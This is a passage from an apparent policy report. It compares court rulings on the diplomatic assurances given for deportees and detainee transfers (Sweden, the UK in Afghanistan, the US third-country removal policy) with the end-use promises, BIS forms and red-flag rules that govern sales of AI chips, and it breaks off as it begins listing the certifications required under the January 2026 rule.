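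This is the clearest case in which a court treated a government's broken promise to one country as a reason to doubt its promise to another. The British government responded with a binding treaty and an act of Parliament that declared Rwanda safe, but a new government abandoned the scheme in July 2024. Chip sellers might likewise ask what a buyer did with servers from other suppliers, though few have a body like UNHCR that could tell them.

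### American judges and the State Department's word

American courts have usually asked whether they may examine a promise at all. In *Munaf v. Geren* (2008), two American citizens held by US forces in Iraq tried to stop their transfer to the Iraqi authorities for prosecution, saying that they would face torture. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. It held that the political branches, not judges, should assess such fears, and it noted the government's policy of not transferring anyone who was likely to face torture. Three justices added that they might think differently if the government transferred someone knowing that torture was probable.

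In *Kiyemba v. Obama* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington applied *Munaf* to detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Courts have reason to defer in this way because the State Department has information that judges lack, and a foreign government may promise more in private than it would in open court. But the government that vouches for the promise also wants to transfer the detainee. Judges in Strasbourg and Britain had this conflict of interest in mind when they insisted on hearing the evidence.

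Immigration cases went differently at first. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Murphy, 2026), by a federal judge in Boston, recounts the case of Khouzam, a Coptic Christian from Egypt. American immigration law had protected him from return because Egypt would probably torture him. Three years later, officials detained him at a routine appointment and told his lawyer by letter that they found Egypt's promise not to torture him credible. In 2008 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that he was entitled to see the evidence and to challenge Egypt's reliability before a neutral decision-maker. The court did not decide whether Egypt would keep its promise.

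By 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had handled only four cases that involved assurances, apparently including Khouzam's. Its inspector general reported a consensus that assurances had to be specific to the case, not the country.

### One promise for everybody

DHS changed this on March 30, 2025, with new guidance on removing people to "third countries", which their immigration proceedings had never named as destinations. If the receiving country has promised not to persecute or torture people removed from the United States, and the State Department believes it, officers may remove someone "without the need for further procedures" and need not tell the person where they are going.

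If the department has no credible promise, officers must name the destination but must not ask whether the person is afraid of being sent there. Someone who says so without being asked generally gets a screening within 24 hours, and must show then that persecution or torture is more likely than not, which is the standard for winning at a full hearing. Four people filed a class action against third-country removals, *D.V.D. v. Department of Homeland Security*, a week before the guidance appeared.

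Judge Murphy, who heard the case, ruled in February 2026 that the policy was unlawful. He complained that "nobody really knows anything about these purported 'assurances'", including whom they covered and why the government believed them. Under the policy, a person could not find out whether a promise existed. The Strasbourg court first asks whether the judges have seen an assurance's terms and whether those terms are specific. The American policy would have failed both tests.

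His main argument about blanket promises, a more practical one, was that a government can promise in general terms that its own officers will not torture, but cannot plausibly promise to protect someone from a hostile family or a gang without knowing who the person is. That protection matters because American law counts some private violence as torture if officials acquiesce in it. Murphy therefore read the regulation on assurances, which refers to "an alien" and then to "the alien", as requiring both a promise about the individual and a separate judgment on whether that promise was reliable.

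Government lawyers argued that a hearing would be pointless, because the executive's decision that a country will not torture someone is conclusive. Murphy replied that immigration judges, who are themselves executive officials, routinely decide that question, and that appeals courts review their decisions. A court might also have to decide a purely legal question, such as whether a hard labor camp amounts to torture, if a country reliably promised to do nothing worse to a deportee.

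He accepted that the government had a real interest in speed, since some people cannot go home and no other country will take them. But officials used to ask a foreign government for a promise only after a particular person had won protection from torture. Under the new practice, they can collect promises before they know who will need them. ABC News' *Appeals court rejects swift deportation of immigrants to third countries* (2026) counted formal deals with 35 countries and quoted an estimate by the advocacy group Human Rights First that the United States had spent nearly $50 million on them. A country paid to take deportees has a reason to sign a deal, but not necessarily to look after the people it takes.

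### People sent on

The case of O.C.G., one of the four plaintiffs, shows how onward transfer can undo legal protection. An immigration judge had barred his removal to Guatemala, where he had suffered sexual violence. He testified that attackers had also raped him and held him hostage in Mexico, and the judge told him that the government could not send him to Mexico. Officials put him on a bus there anyway, and he was soon back in Guatemala. The government told Murphy's court under oath that O.C.G. had said he was not afraid of Mexico, then admitted that it had no witness who could support this. Murphy ordered the government to bring him back to the United States, and it did.

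In September 2025 the United States flew a group of West Africans to Ghana, several of whom had American orders protecting them from return to Nigeria or Gambia. Five sued in Washington when they learned that Ghana meant to send them home, and Ghana had already sent one of them to Gambia. Government lawyers said that Ghana had explicitly promised not to do this, but that the United States could not control what Ghana did. Judge Tanya Chutkan called the removals part of an apparent effort to evade the law, but ruled that she had no power to intervene.

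*Brief of Senators Shaheen, Durbin, Peters, et al., as Amici Curiae*, a Supreme Court filing, cites that lawsuit and a November 2026 *New York Times* report on the systematic return of immigrants to their home countries despite court orders. Moussa Diawara, a Malian who had lived in the United States for about 25 years, had an order against his removal to Mali. He says Ghanaian officials put him on a flight to Mali within five days of his arrival in Ghana, according to Rahman (2026), in *What the Supreme Court has said about third-country deportations*. DHS responded that Ghana had given "diplomatic assurances for his safety" and questioned whether his fears were credible.

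If Diawara's account is right, the promise failed in under a week, and the sending state responded publicly by citing it. The DHS guidance does not require anyone to follow up. People can also end up back in their home countries without a formal deportation. Nine people whom the United States sent to Cameroon in January 2026 said UN migration officials told them there was no support for claiming asylum there, and they felt their only option was to return to the countries they had fled.

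Onward transfer is also the closest parallel to chip diversion, where the first buyer often passes the chips on. A promise about how the first country will treat someone is worth little if that country can lawfully or quietly hand them to another.

### Where the American case stands

The policy has stayed in force for most of this time. Murphy issued a preliminary order against it in April 2025, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in June without giving reasons. He issued his final ruling in February 2026, and the federal appeals court for New England suspended it too, again without explanation, according to JURIST's *US appeals court allows third-country removal of migrants while case on appeal* (2026).

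On September 18, 2026, the appeals court unanimously upheld Murphy's ruling on the central points. Judge Seth Aframe, who had voted for the suspension in March, wrote for the court that a right to contest removal "means little" without notice of the destination and a real opportunity to object. The court put the ruling into effect five days later, according to Geidner (2026). The Supreme Court soon let the policy resume and agreed to review it, as CBS News' *Supreme Court revives Trump's third-country deportation policy for now* (2026) reported.

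The justices are due to hear argument on December 9, 2026, but they may never decide whether blanket promises are good enough. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, in *Brief for the Petitioners*, argue for the government first that the courts had no jurisdiction over the claims and no authority to set the policy aside for a whole class of people, and then that the policy is lawful. They rely partly on *Munaf*. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Adams, Kang and colleagues, stress in *Opposition to Application to Stay* that the ruling does not stop third-country removals or cancel any deal, and requires only notice and a chance to object.

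US officials put third-country deportations at 25,000 or more, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Political Wire's *Supreme Court Hears Third-Country Deportation Case* (2026). That total includes people who were never covered by an assurance, so it does not measure how often the government relies on one.

### Which conditions decided the cases

The table compares the promises that courts accepted with those they rejected or that failed in part. The American policy is in the right-hand column because of the lower courts' rulings, which the Supreme Court may reverse.

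| Condition | Present | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The promise concerns this person's treatment | Algeria (2009), United States on Assange's prison conditions (2021), Jordan on ill-treatment (2012) | Tunisia (2008), American blanket assurances (2026) |
| Whoever gives it commands the people who must keep it | United States on prison conditions (2021), Jordan on ill-treatment (2012) | India (1996), Jordan on torture evidence (2012), United States on free speech (2024) |
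| The government's reasons for keeping it look stable | Algeria (2009), United States (2021), Jordan (2012) | Libya (2007) |
| It has the ability and the record to keep such a promise | United States (2021) | Rwanda (2023) |
| Somebody independent of it could discover a breach | Algeria, through campaigners and the embassy (2009), Jordan (2012) | Libya (2007), Algeria on a second look (2016) |
| The person can challenge the promise before a judge | Algeria (2009), United States (2021), Jordan (2012) | American blanket assurances (2026) |

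The courts' decisions depended most on whether a government controlled the people who had to keep its promise. The judges rejected India's assurance because it lacked that control, although they believed that India was sincere. Control also explains why Jordan and the United States each gave an adequate assurance on one subject and an inadequate one on another. Rwanda's case is similar, since its government could not rely on its own asylum officials to do what it had agreed. A promise had to be specific, but that was never enough by itself, as the Libyan memorandum shows.

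Judges wanted more checking where they trusted the receiving state less. They asked for no monitor in an American prison, accepted informal checks in Algeria for a time, and wanted regular visits in Jordan. In Libya, a formal monitor did not satisfy them because he would have worked for the ruler's son. Good faith was not enough for the government to win when the receiving state lacked control or capacity. Promises did not have to be legally binding, since the Jordanian memorandum that courts accepted on ill-treatment was probably not.

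This pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only a handful of cases and the courts applied different standards of review. For a chip exporter, it implies that a buyer's sincerity should matter less than whether the buyer controls everyone who will handle the servers, and that an unfamiliar buyer needs an independent monitor.

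## How monitoring of transferred detainees failed

According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in Abu Qatada's case, the intervening groups Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and JUSTICE argued that monitoring a diplomatic assurance has four weaknesses. Visitors cannot detect torture that officials carefully hide. The visiting arrangements compare badly with those of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Local monitors often lack independence and the power to enter a prison or stop abuse, and may face intimidation themselves. Neither government gains by finding a breach. The judges accepted Jordan's monitors anyway, but monitoring had already failed in most of these ways after two deportations from Sweden and hundreds of prisoner transfers in Afghanistan.

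### Five weeks without a visitor

Ahmed Agiza, an Egyptian, claimed asylum in Sweden in September 2000. An Egyptian military court had convicted him in his absence of belonging to a terrorist group, and the Swedish Security Police considered him dangerous. According to the UN Committee against Torture's *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), a Swedish official went to Cairo on December 12, 2001 to ask Egypt to promise not to torture or execute him and to try him fairly. Egypt gave the assurances the next day. On December 18 the Swedish government rejected his asylum claim, and that night an American plane took him and another Egyptian, Alzery, to Cairo. No court could review the decision, and Agiza's lawyer received notice of it a day after he had gone.

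Sweden took care to get the promise from the head of Egypt's security service, and the Swedish government later argued that nobody in Egypt was better placed to keep it. Sweden was much less careful about checking that the promise was kept. It told Egypt that the Swedish embassy should be able to visit Agiza, but made no effective arrangements for the visits.

The Swedish ambassador first saw the two men on January 23, 2002, five weeks after they landed. The Egyptian security service had interrogated them for thirty days elsewhere in Cairo and had only just moved them to Tora prison. According to SIAC, the British tribunal, the Swedes delayed because they felt that asking to see Agiza would show a lack of confidence in the Egyptians. Sweden could have avoided this problem by agreeing on visit dates before the plane left.

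The UN Committee against Torture, which hears complaints under the treaty banning torture, ruled on Agiza's case in May 2005. It held that Sweden knew or should have known that Egypt regularly tortured detainees, especially those held for political or security reasons. At a Stockholm airport, masked American agents had chained and hooded the men and cut off their clothes while Swedish police looked on. The Committee thought this treatment confirmed the danger of torture. The assurances could not remove that danger, and they included no means of enforcement.

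The UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises a different treaty, ruled on Alzery's case in 2006 and examined the visits in more detail. It found that Sweden had neglected "a period of maximum exposure to risk of harm" by starting the visits five weeks after the deportation. Sweden had also failed to insist on seeing Alzery in private or to bring medical and forensic experts, even after serious allegations had emerged. Sweden did not contest that the deportation had violated the ban on torture, but it did not concede that Egypt had tortured him. Neither committee ruled on whether Egypt had, because the complaints were against Sweden. SIAC, however, referred to "the confirmed torture of Agiza".

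One member of the Committee against Torture, Alexander Yakovlev, dissented in Agiza's case. He argued that most of the evidence concerned events after the deportation, and that Sweden had acted in good faith when it obtained the unequivocal guarantee that the UN's expert on torture recommended in 2002. His warning about hindsight is fair. But Yakovlev did not quote the rest of the recommendation, in which the expert also asked for a system to monitor the person's treatment. Sweden knew on December 18 that it had not set one up.

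Canada made a similar mistake with another Egyptian, Mahjoub. In 2006 its Federal Court held that it was patently unreasonable for a minister to rely on Egypt's assurances. Egypt gave them in two diplomatic notes that did not mention monitoring, and nothing suggested that Canada had asked for any.

### Nearly thirty visits

Swedish diplomats went back to see Agiza about once a month. By March 2005 they had made almost thirty visits, which the Swedish government cited as evidence that the assurances worked. It contrasted this with Turkey, whose embassy had visited two men only once, more than two and a half years after Turkey extradited them to Uzbekistan. The Strasbourg court had not found that those extraditions violated the ban on torture.

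The visits usually took place in the prison superintendent's office and lasted about 45 minutes, and the hosts offered soft drinks. Agiza had clean clothes and a trimmed beard. In March 2002 he took off his shirt at the ambassador's request, and the ambassador saw no sign of torture. But Agiza had told his parents that his interrogators gave him electric shocks, and a diplomat without medical training may not recognize the traces, if there are any.

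Agiza's parents had seen him on January 23, just before the ambassador did. They said that an officer was holding him up, that his face and feet were swollen and that he seemed close to collapse. The ambassador saw no signs of abuse, and Sweden treated this as refuting their account. Sweden had not sent a doctor, who could have settled the question. When Agiza was retried in 2004, the military court refused his request for a forensic examination, although, according to his lawyer, a prison doctor had recorded injuries.

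Agiza's answers depended on who was asking. When a Swedish radio reporter asked him in February 2002 whether he had been tortured, he said he could not comment. In April he was evasive with the ambassador at first, then said that nobody had mistreated him. In March 2003, at the tenth visit, he told Swedish officials that he had been tortured. When they asked why he had not said so earlier, he answered that it no longer mattered what he said. According to his lawyer, Swedish officials first met him entirely in private in July 2004, two and a half years after his return, and an officer warned him beforehand that "we have ears and eyes".

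Courts want a promise about a named detainee, but a detainee who is the only one visited is hard to protect. If the monitors raise a complaint with the prison, the guards know who made it. For this reason the Red Cross never visits just one detainee, and the UN's expert on torture rejected the idea that visits to a single person could be an effective safeguard. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee has declined to monitor assurances at all.

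Agiza's mother said he told her in April 2002 that he had received more electric shocks after the January visit. The UN Committee against Torture's *Ms. Hanan Ahmed Fouad Abd El Khalek Attia v. Sweden* (2003) adds her claim that prison officers had urged him to refuse further visits from the ambassador. No independent witness confirmed either claim, but believing that such things happen is enough to keep a prisoner quiet. In the case of Lai Cheong Sing, a fugitive wanted by China, a Canadian judge accepted that victims of torture are often too afraid of retaliation to speak to monitors.

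Release doesn't always remove the fear. Egypt freed Alzery in October 2003 without charging him, but under strict conditions. When an interpreter from the Swedish embassy later phoned him, he appeared not to know about the complaint his lawyer had filed, and Sweden questioned whether the lawyer had authority to act for him. According to his lawyer, a senior Swedish official thought the phone was probably tapped. The Human Rights Committee said it had to treat what Alzery said on such a call with considerable caution, and Sweden withdrew the objection.

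### The report that Sweden held back

Agiza and Alzery complained to the ambassador on January 23, 2002, in the presence of Egyptian officials. They said that interrogators had kept them blindfolded, that their cells measured 1.5 by 1.5 meters, and that guards had stopped them from sleeping and hit them on the way to and from interrogation. Agiza also said that an interrogator had threatened his family and that he had waited ten days for his ulcer medicine. The ambassador reported all this to Stockholm, adding that it was impossible to judge whether the complaints were true and that the men had not alleged "systematic, physical torture".

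Six weeks later, Sweden described the same visit to the Committee against Torture, which was deciding whether Sweden could also deport Agiza's wife, Hanan Attia. According to the Committee's summary, Sweden said that Agiza had no complaints about his treatment in prison and, when asked about abuse, did not claim any. Agiza had praised Tora prison, where he had just arrived, but Sweden left out what he had said about the previous thirty days.

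In November 2003 the Committee ruled that Sweden could deport Attia, partly because it was satisfied with assurances that Swedish officials were regularly monitoring. By then Sweden had told the Committee about Agiza's March 2003 claim that he had been tortured, but had not shared the ambassador's first report. Agiza's lawyer gave the Committee that report in 2004, after getting it from a lawyer for the other deported man. In 2005 the Committee cited the report, which it had lacked in 2003, as one reason for reaching a different conclusion about Agiza, and held that Sweden had broken its duty to cooperate. By then Attia was safe from deportation because Sweden had granted her permanent residence on humanitarian grounds.

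Sweden gave two reasons for holding back the report. If Agiza's claims were true, publicity might lead to reprisals against him, and if they were false, it might damage relations with Egypt and make the visits harder. The first reason deserves some respect, since Agiza was still in an Egyptian prison. But together the two reasons justify withholding a prisoner's claims whether or not they are true.

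The Swedish government became much more active after a television program in May 2004 described what had happened at the airport. It sent a former deputy prime minister to Cairo to request an independent inquiry with international medical experts. The head of Egypt's intelligence service dismissed the allegations in two letters and did not answer the request. Egypt's foreign minister told the ambassador that an international inquiry would probably look like interference, and that it would be difficult to prove after several years that the detainees had not been ill-treated. Sweden was partly responsible for this difficulty because it had not sent a doctor in the first weeks.

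### Four hundred prisoners in Afghanistan

British troops in Afghanistan could generally hold a suspected insurgent for only 96 hours before releasing him or handing him to the Afghan authorities. From July 2006 they handed over more than 400 people, most of them to the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence service. Afghanistan had promised in an April 2006 memorandum to respect its human rights obligations and allow visits. In autumn 2007 it also agreed, in an exchange of letters, that visitors could interview prisoners in private.

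Maya Evans, a British peace activist, asked the courts to stop the transfers. The High Court's *Evans, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Defence* (2010) describes a long record of reported torture by the NDS. Given that record, the judges thought prisoners handed over by British troops would face a real risk of torture or serious mistreatment without specific safeguards. Interrogators had a motive to use torture because Afghan prosecutors depended on confessions. A British official had written in 2007 that every conviction in Helmand, where most British troops were fighting, was based on a confession.

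The written assurances did not reassure the judges much. The NDS was not a party to the memorandum, apparently by deliberate decision, and the defense minister who signed it said at the time that he had no authority over the NDS. In early 2009 the head of the NDS, Dr. Saleh, still claimed that it had no direct obligations under the memorandum unless the president ordered it to comply. He did not confirm that it would comply until March 2010. Three weeks later the head of the NDS office in Helmand refused to let British officials in, saying that he had not received Saleh's letter and that the letter had no authority.

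British officials also lost track of prisoners. The NDS moved some of them to Pol-i-Charki, a large Justice Ministry prison in Kabul with poor records, without telling the British. When officials went there to look for them in March 2009 and the following months, several prisoners said that the NDS had mistreated them in 2007 and 2008. The Ministry of Defence accepted that the complaints about the NDS's investigation department in Kabul were potentially credible. The NDS's own inquiry confirmed one complaint, and the man who had headed the department at the time lost his job.

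Other monitoring was incomplete. Afghanistan's own human rights commission had difficulty getting in and did not regularly visit individual prisoners. The Red Cross saw prisoners, but its duty of confidentiality prevented it from telling Britain what it found. A government that relies on the Red Cross therefore knows that visits take place but not what prisoners say.

Canada's original agreement with Afghanistan lacked the provisions on access and monitoring that Britain had obtained. Canada suspended transfers in 2007 after prisoners its troops had handed over alleged ill-treatment, and resumed them once it had strengthened its visits. Amnesty International called for a general halt that November, but Britain refused. Britain did stop transfers to the NDS in Kabul in December 2008, with one later exception, after the NDS refused to let British officials visit prisoners there. It also stopped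 transfers to the NDS in Kandahar because of a single allegation, and resumed them in February 2010. So a sending state will sometimes stop transfers when it loses access or hears an allegation, despite the groups' argument about incentives.

In June 2010 the High Court upheld the ban on transfers to Kabul but allowed the others to continue if Britain strengthened the safeguards. The BBC's *'Partial victory' in challenge to UK Taliban transfers* described the ruling as "a partial victory" for Evans. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Torture and the Transfer of Prisoners* explains that the judges expected regular and full access to detainees to protect them in general, though isolated abuse might still occur. Three days after the ruling, the defense secretary told Parliament he was pleased to say the court had "found UK practices are lawful" (Fox 2010, *Written Statements*).

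Peace News' *Legal action stops Afghan torture transfers* reports that Britain later halted transfers to the Afghan authorities in Kabul, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah, after Evans's lawyers won permission for another review. The lawyers' main example was Serdar Mohammed, an Afghan farmer whom British troops had detained in 2010.

### What the British deportations add

Defenders of assurances can reply that Sweden and Afghanistan are poor examples. SIAC called Agiza's case a warning against "simple reliance on a form of words and diplomatic monitoring", but thought Abu Qatada's was different because Britain had closer ties to Jordan than Sweden had to Egypt, monitors would arrive sooner, and neither government would take offense at a visit. A British court had also examined Jordan's promise before he was deported.

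Anderson and Walker give the fullest account of what happened to the people Britain deported with assurances. Of the nine it sent to Algeria, seven were not detained on return, even briefly. This is the best outcome in the British record, because the danger of torture is greatest in custody and monitors had much less to check when a man was not detained.

But nobody could say how the Algerians fared after that. Their only monitor was the British embassy, which had given them a phone number and had very little contact with them. When Anderson visited in May 2014, embassy staff told him they did not know where any of the nine were. The ambassador wrote to his successor that monitoring them had never been realistic because Algeria was sensitive about its sovereignty, but that he had never doubted Algeria's word. The embassy also had no contact with the Algerian service that would probably have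 held the men if they had been arrested. Although British officials had received no reports of torture from Algeria, they had no reliable way of getting such reports.

Britain had chosen local monitors in the four other countries where its arrangements survived. Anderson found that their written instructions covered two conditions. The monitors had to be independent of the receiving state in their staffing, funding and ability to report frankly. They also needed staff trained to recognize the physical and psychological signs of abuse, and access to independent lawyers, doctors and forensic specialists. Sweden's diplomats met only the first condition.

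Finding such monitors is difficult. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch will not do the work because they oppose deportation with assurances, so Britain had to fund local organizations that might be vulnerable to pressure from their own governments. When Anderson met the staff of Jordan's Adaleh Centre, Britain was providing half of the centre's funding, and the staff complained that the embassy's interventions were not always effective. Britain also thought it unrealistic to keep monitors always ready, and expected to have time to train them between identifying a suspect and deporting him. That was reasonable in Britain, where appeals took years, but it would not have worked in Sweden, which deported Agiza within hours of deciding to.

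### What made a visit informative

A visit is informative only if a mistreated prisoner would probably look or answer differently from a well-treated one. With a guard in the room, both are likely to say they have no complaints. Sweden's thirty visits to Agiza were therefore much weaker evidence than their number suggests, and the tenth was informative mainly because he had given up hope that silence would help him. American officials who inspected replica servers in a warehouse had the same difficulty, because an honest buyer's servers would have looked much the same.

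Prisoners complained more once they had left the custody of the people they accused. The British government defended its earlier visits to prisoners held by the NDS by saying that officials could at least check that the men were present, in good physical shape and not visibly afraid. But most of the complaints came from Pol-i-Charki, a prison the NDS did not run, where British officials began holding private interviews in June 2009. Even there, one man withdrew his consent to an investigation. Monitors may therefore learn more by following a prisoner to his next place of detention than by returning to the first one, but only if they know where he has gone, and by then it will be too late to protect him.

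When more prisoners are transferred, each is harder to track, but their complaints are easier to believe because they can corroborate one another. Four men gave the British broadly consistent accounts of abuse by the NDS in Kabul, and the government took them more seriously than the lone complaints from elsewhere. The Independent reported that lawyers for Evans counted 66 alleged cases of torture in the city. Agiza had only Alzery and his own parents to back up his account. The Ministry of Defence argued that complaints were few compared with the number of transfers, but that is weak evidence if officials saw many of the prisoners in groups or in front of guards, where they may have been afraid to complain.

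It also matters who reads the monitors' findings. Sweden could describe the ambassador's first report as it liked until a lawyer obtained the full text. In Evans's case, the court required the British government to search its files and disclose what its officials had heard, which the judges called a "massive, costly and time-consuming" exercise. Without that disclosure, the public would have known much less about the refused visits and the missing prisoners.

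A sending state needs something it can still withhold when monitoring goes wrong. Britain expected to capture more prisoners, so it could stop handing them over in Kabul. Sweden had warned Egypt that a breach would affect other European cases, but it had already delivered both men and could do little more than write letters. A company that ships servers every month has more leverage than a government that deports one man, because it can stop later shipments.

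The prospect of further transfers does not guarantee that the receiving agency will keep its promises, however. The High Court was not convinced that fear of losing British transfers would make the NDS keep the agreement. Afghanistan's human rights commission reported in 2009 that its monitoring had reduced torture in some Afghan agencies but not in the NDS, which had refused to cooperate with it.

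## What buyers of AI chips promise, and to whom

Two governments that agree on a diplomatic assurance both know who will hold the detainee, but a company that sells AI chips often doesn't know who will end up with them, because several other companies may buy and resell them first.

### The sales chain

At its longest, the chain has five links:

chip designer → server builder → distributor → reseller → end user

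Nvidia is the main designer of AI chips, and companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo build its chips into servers. As Avellar explains, some end users buy directly from the designer or a server builder. Others buy through resellers, and a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply those resellers. The resellers are numerous smaller firms around the world, so the US government knows least about the companies closest to the end user.

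Companies along the chain make different promises, some of them to each other and some to BIS, the US export control agency.

| Promise | Who makes it | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller's own certification, as in the Thai order | Buyer | Seller |
| Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser | Buyer, and the company receiving the goods | Exporter, to support a license application |
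| PRC End-User Statement | Chinese importer, with the seal of China's Ministry of Commerce | Exporter, to support a license application |
| Certifications in a license application | Exporter | BIS |
| License conditions | Exporter, and any other party that a condition names | BIS |
| Validated end user's undertakings | Data center operator | Exporter and BIS |

### What the buyer signs

The Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser is the standard American end-use promise. The ultimate consignee is the company abroad that will receive the goods, not a bank or freight forwarder. Buyers can use Form BIS-711 or their own letterhead, and BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* prescribes the wording. The buyer says whether it will use the goods itself, build them into a product, resell them unchanged or re-export them, and names the countries involved. It promises not to pass the goods to an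 unapproved country, or to anyone if it has reason to believe they will end up somewhere inconsistent with the statement. If the facts change, it must promptly send a new statement. It acknowledges that lying could lead to prison, a fine or the loss of access to American exports.

A reseller signs the same form but chooses a different option. It can promise to resell the goods for use in, say, Malaysia without naming a customer, so its promise is much vaguer than an end user's. Declaring an intention to resell does not give it permission to do so, because a license covers resale only if the exporter specifically asked for it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

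eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires the signer to have personal knowledge of the facts, authority to bind the company, and power to control how the goods are used and disposed of. The European Court of Human Rights asked similar questions about the Jordanian officials behind the promise to Britain. But a reseller's director can control the goods only until they are sold.

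BIS seldom requires this form. Outside China, a license application must include it only for certain major military equipment or when BIS asks for it in a particular case. Many chip sales did not need a license. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that in May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, but kept it for China and some other countries and for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Until a November 2026 rule extended the requirement to five more countries, including Thailand and Malaysia, local companies there could buy AI servers without promising the US government anything, and any promises they made were to the seller.

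Some of these private promises are not written down. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, describes Nvidia's requirement that its cloud customers sell at least 51 percent of their services to companies that are not Chinese. According to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same reporting, Nvidia gave the instruction orally, without putting it in any document, and its sales and regional teams monitor compliance. The requirement applies worldwide but only to future contracts. Even under this limit, 49 percent of a very large data center is a great deal of computing power, and an outsider would have trouble proving that a customer had agreed to the limit.

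BIS's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* requires a China-specific form for any computer that needs a license for China, and for other controlled goods once the licensed items in an order are worth more than $50,000. The Chinese importer obtains the form from China's Ministry of Commerce, where an official signs and seals it. It lists the importer, exporter, end user, end use, quantity and value. Orders for Hong Kong do not need one.

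This is the only document in an ordinary chip sale that resembles a diplomatic assurance, because a government signs it. But it need not include any promise by the ministry to prevent diversion or admit inspectors. The American form does contain a promise not to divert, but it can replace this document only for spare parts worth $75,000 or less.

### What a license adds

BIS grants a license based on what the exporter has told it. Under BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, making a false statement or concealing a material fact voids the license from the day it was issued. The license covers only the goods, uses and parties described in the application. The exporter is responsible for every condition unless it is directed at someone else, such as the end user, and must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them.

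Unlike Jordan's promises about people already returned, these promises can expire. If the US stops requiring a license to export the goods, a foreign buyer is no longer bound by the license conditions it agreed to, even for chips it already has. The general export rules still apply.

A data center operator can also apply to BIS for advance approval as a Data Center Validated End User. Under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, BIS and other agencies review the operator's record, its ability to guard against misuse and diversion, its relationships with other companies, and the export controls of the country it is in. The operator may use the chips only at its own approved sites. By January 15 and July 15 each year, it must report its current inventory, when the chips arrived, who received them, how it is using its computing power, who its customers are, and what they use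 that power for. According to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the regulation, the operator must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

Of all the chip assurances, this one comes closest to what the courts wanted from Jordan. The promises cover named buildings that the operator controls, and the US government has a right to inspect them. But the operator writes the twice-yearly reports itself, so their value depends on how often officials check them. According to Avellar, ordinary record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. An inspector who visits an ordinary buyer may therefore know how many chips the company has received over the years, but not how many should be at that site.

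Data center operators in China cannot apply, because BIS excludes countries under an American arms embargo.

### What the seller has to know

Many American export rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user, use or destination. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the chips will go to a forbidden buyer, as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided the facts. According to the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement, this wording in the export rules dates from 1996, and US anti-bribery law has used the same definition since 1988.

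BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lets a seller rely on what the buyer says, and repeat it in the documents the seller files, if nothing about the order is suspicious. The seller has no duty to "go behind" the customer's word. BIS calls suspicious circumstances red flags and lists more than two dozen. Examples include a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, a customer who turns down routine installation, a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers, and an order for advanced computing equipment whose final user is uncertain.

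A seller who sees a red flag must ask about it. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should withdraw or submit the facts to BIS, because a seller who proceeds risks being treated as having known about the problem.

Sellers may not protect themselves by avoiding information, a practice BIS calls self-blinding. For example, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning where the goods are going, and BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, but prosecutors have not charged Super Micro over what two of its senior people allegedly knew.

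Under these rules, an exporter may believe the buyer until something looks wrong, whereas the Strasbourg court expects a government to dispel doubts about the risk. Trusting the buyer is sensible for most goods, because most buyers are honest and nobody could investigate every order. It works much less well for a product that professional smugglers want, because they can also read the list of red flags and prepare an order that raises none of them.

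The system also has a gap on ownership. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It also added a red flag that requires a seller who learns that a blacklisted company owns part of a buyer to find out how large the stake is. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps both measures on hold until January 10, 2027.

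### Why liability weakens after a resale

Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what resellers do with the chips unless they know that a reseller intends to divert them. When chips pass through several resellers, Nvidia and the server builders may never deal with the end user or see anything it signed. Each seller can honestly repeat what its own customer said. BIS may then receive several documents that name the same end user but all rely on one company's statement.

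The resellers remain liable because the US government holds that its export law "follows the goods" to foreign owners. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company on its own. A criminal case is harder, since the Justice Department must indict the person and usually get another government to extradite them. Tracing chips through a foreign company's records may also be impractical without that government's cooperation. So the companies that know what happened tend to be out of BIS's reach, and those it can most easily punish usually lack the knowledge that would make them liable.

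Avellar concludes that checking export documents would mainly help confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. These checks would not cover indirect sales, and a sophisticated buyer can forge papers or hide behind other companies.

### The January 2026 rule

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a license to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must fall below limits on memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP). TPP combines operations per second with the length of the numbers processed. The Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X both qualify.

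Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify for the relaxed license review. BIS still presumes that it will refuse re-exports from other countries and transfers between companies inside China. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, so they have to enter the United States first to qualify. Importers then pay a 25 percent duty, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The duty may be how the government collects the 25 percent share of sales that President Trump announced, since the law forbids it to charge a fee for a license.

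To qualify, the exporter must supply nine certifications.

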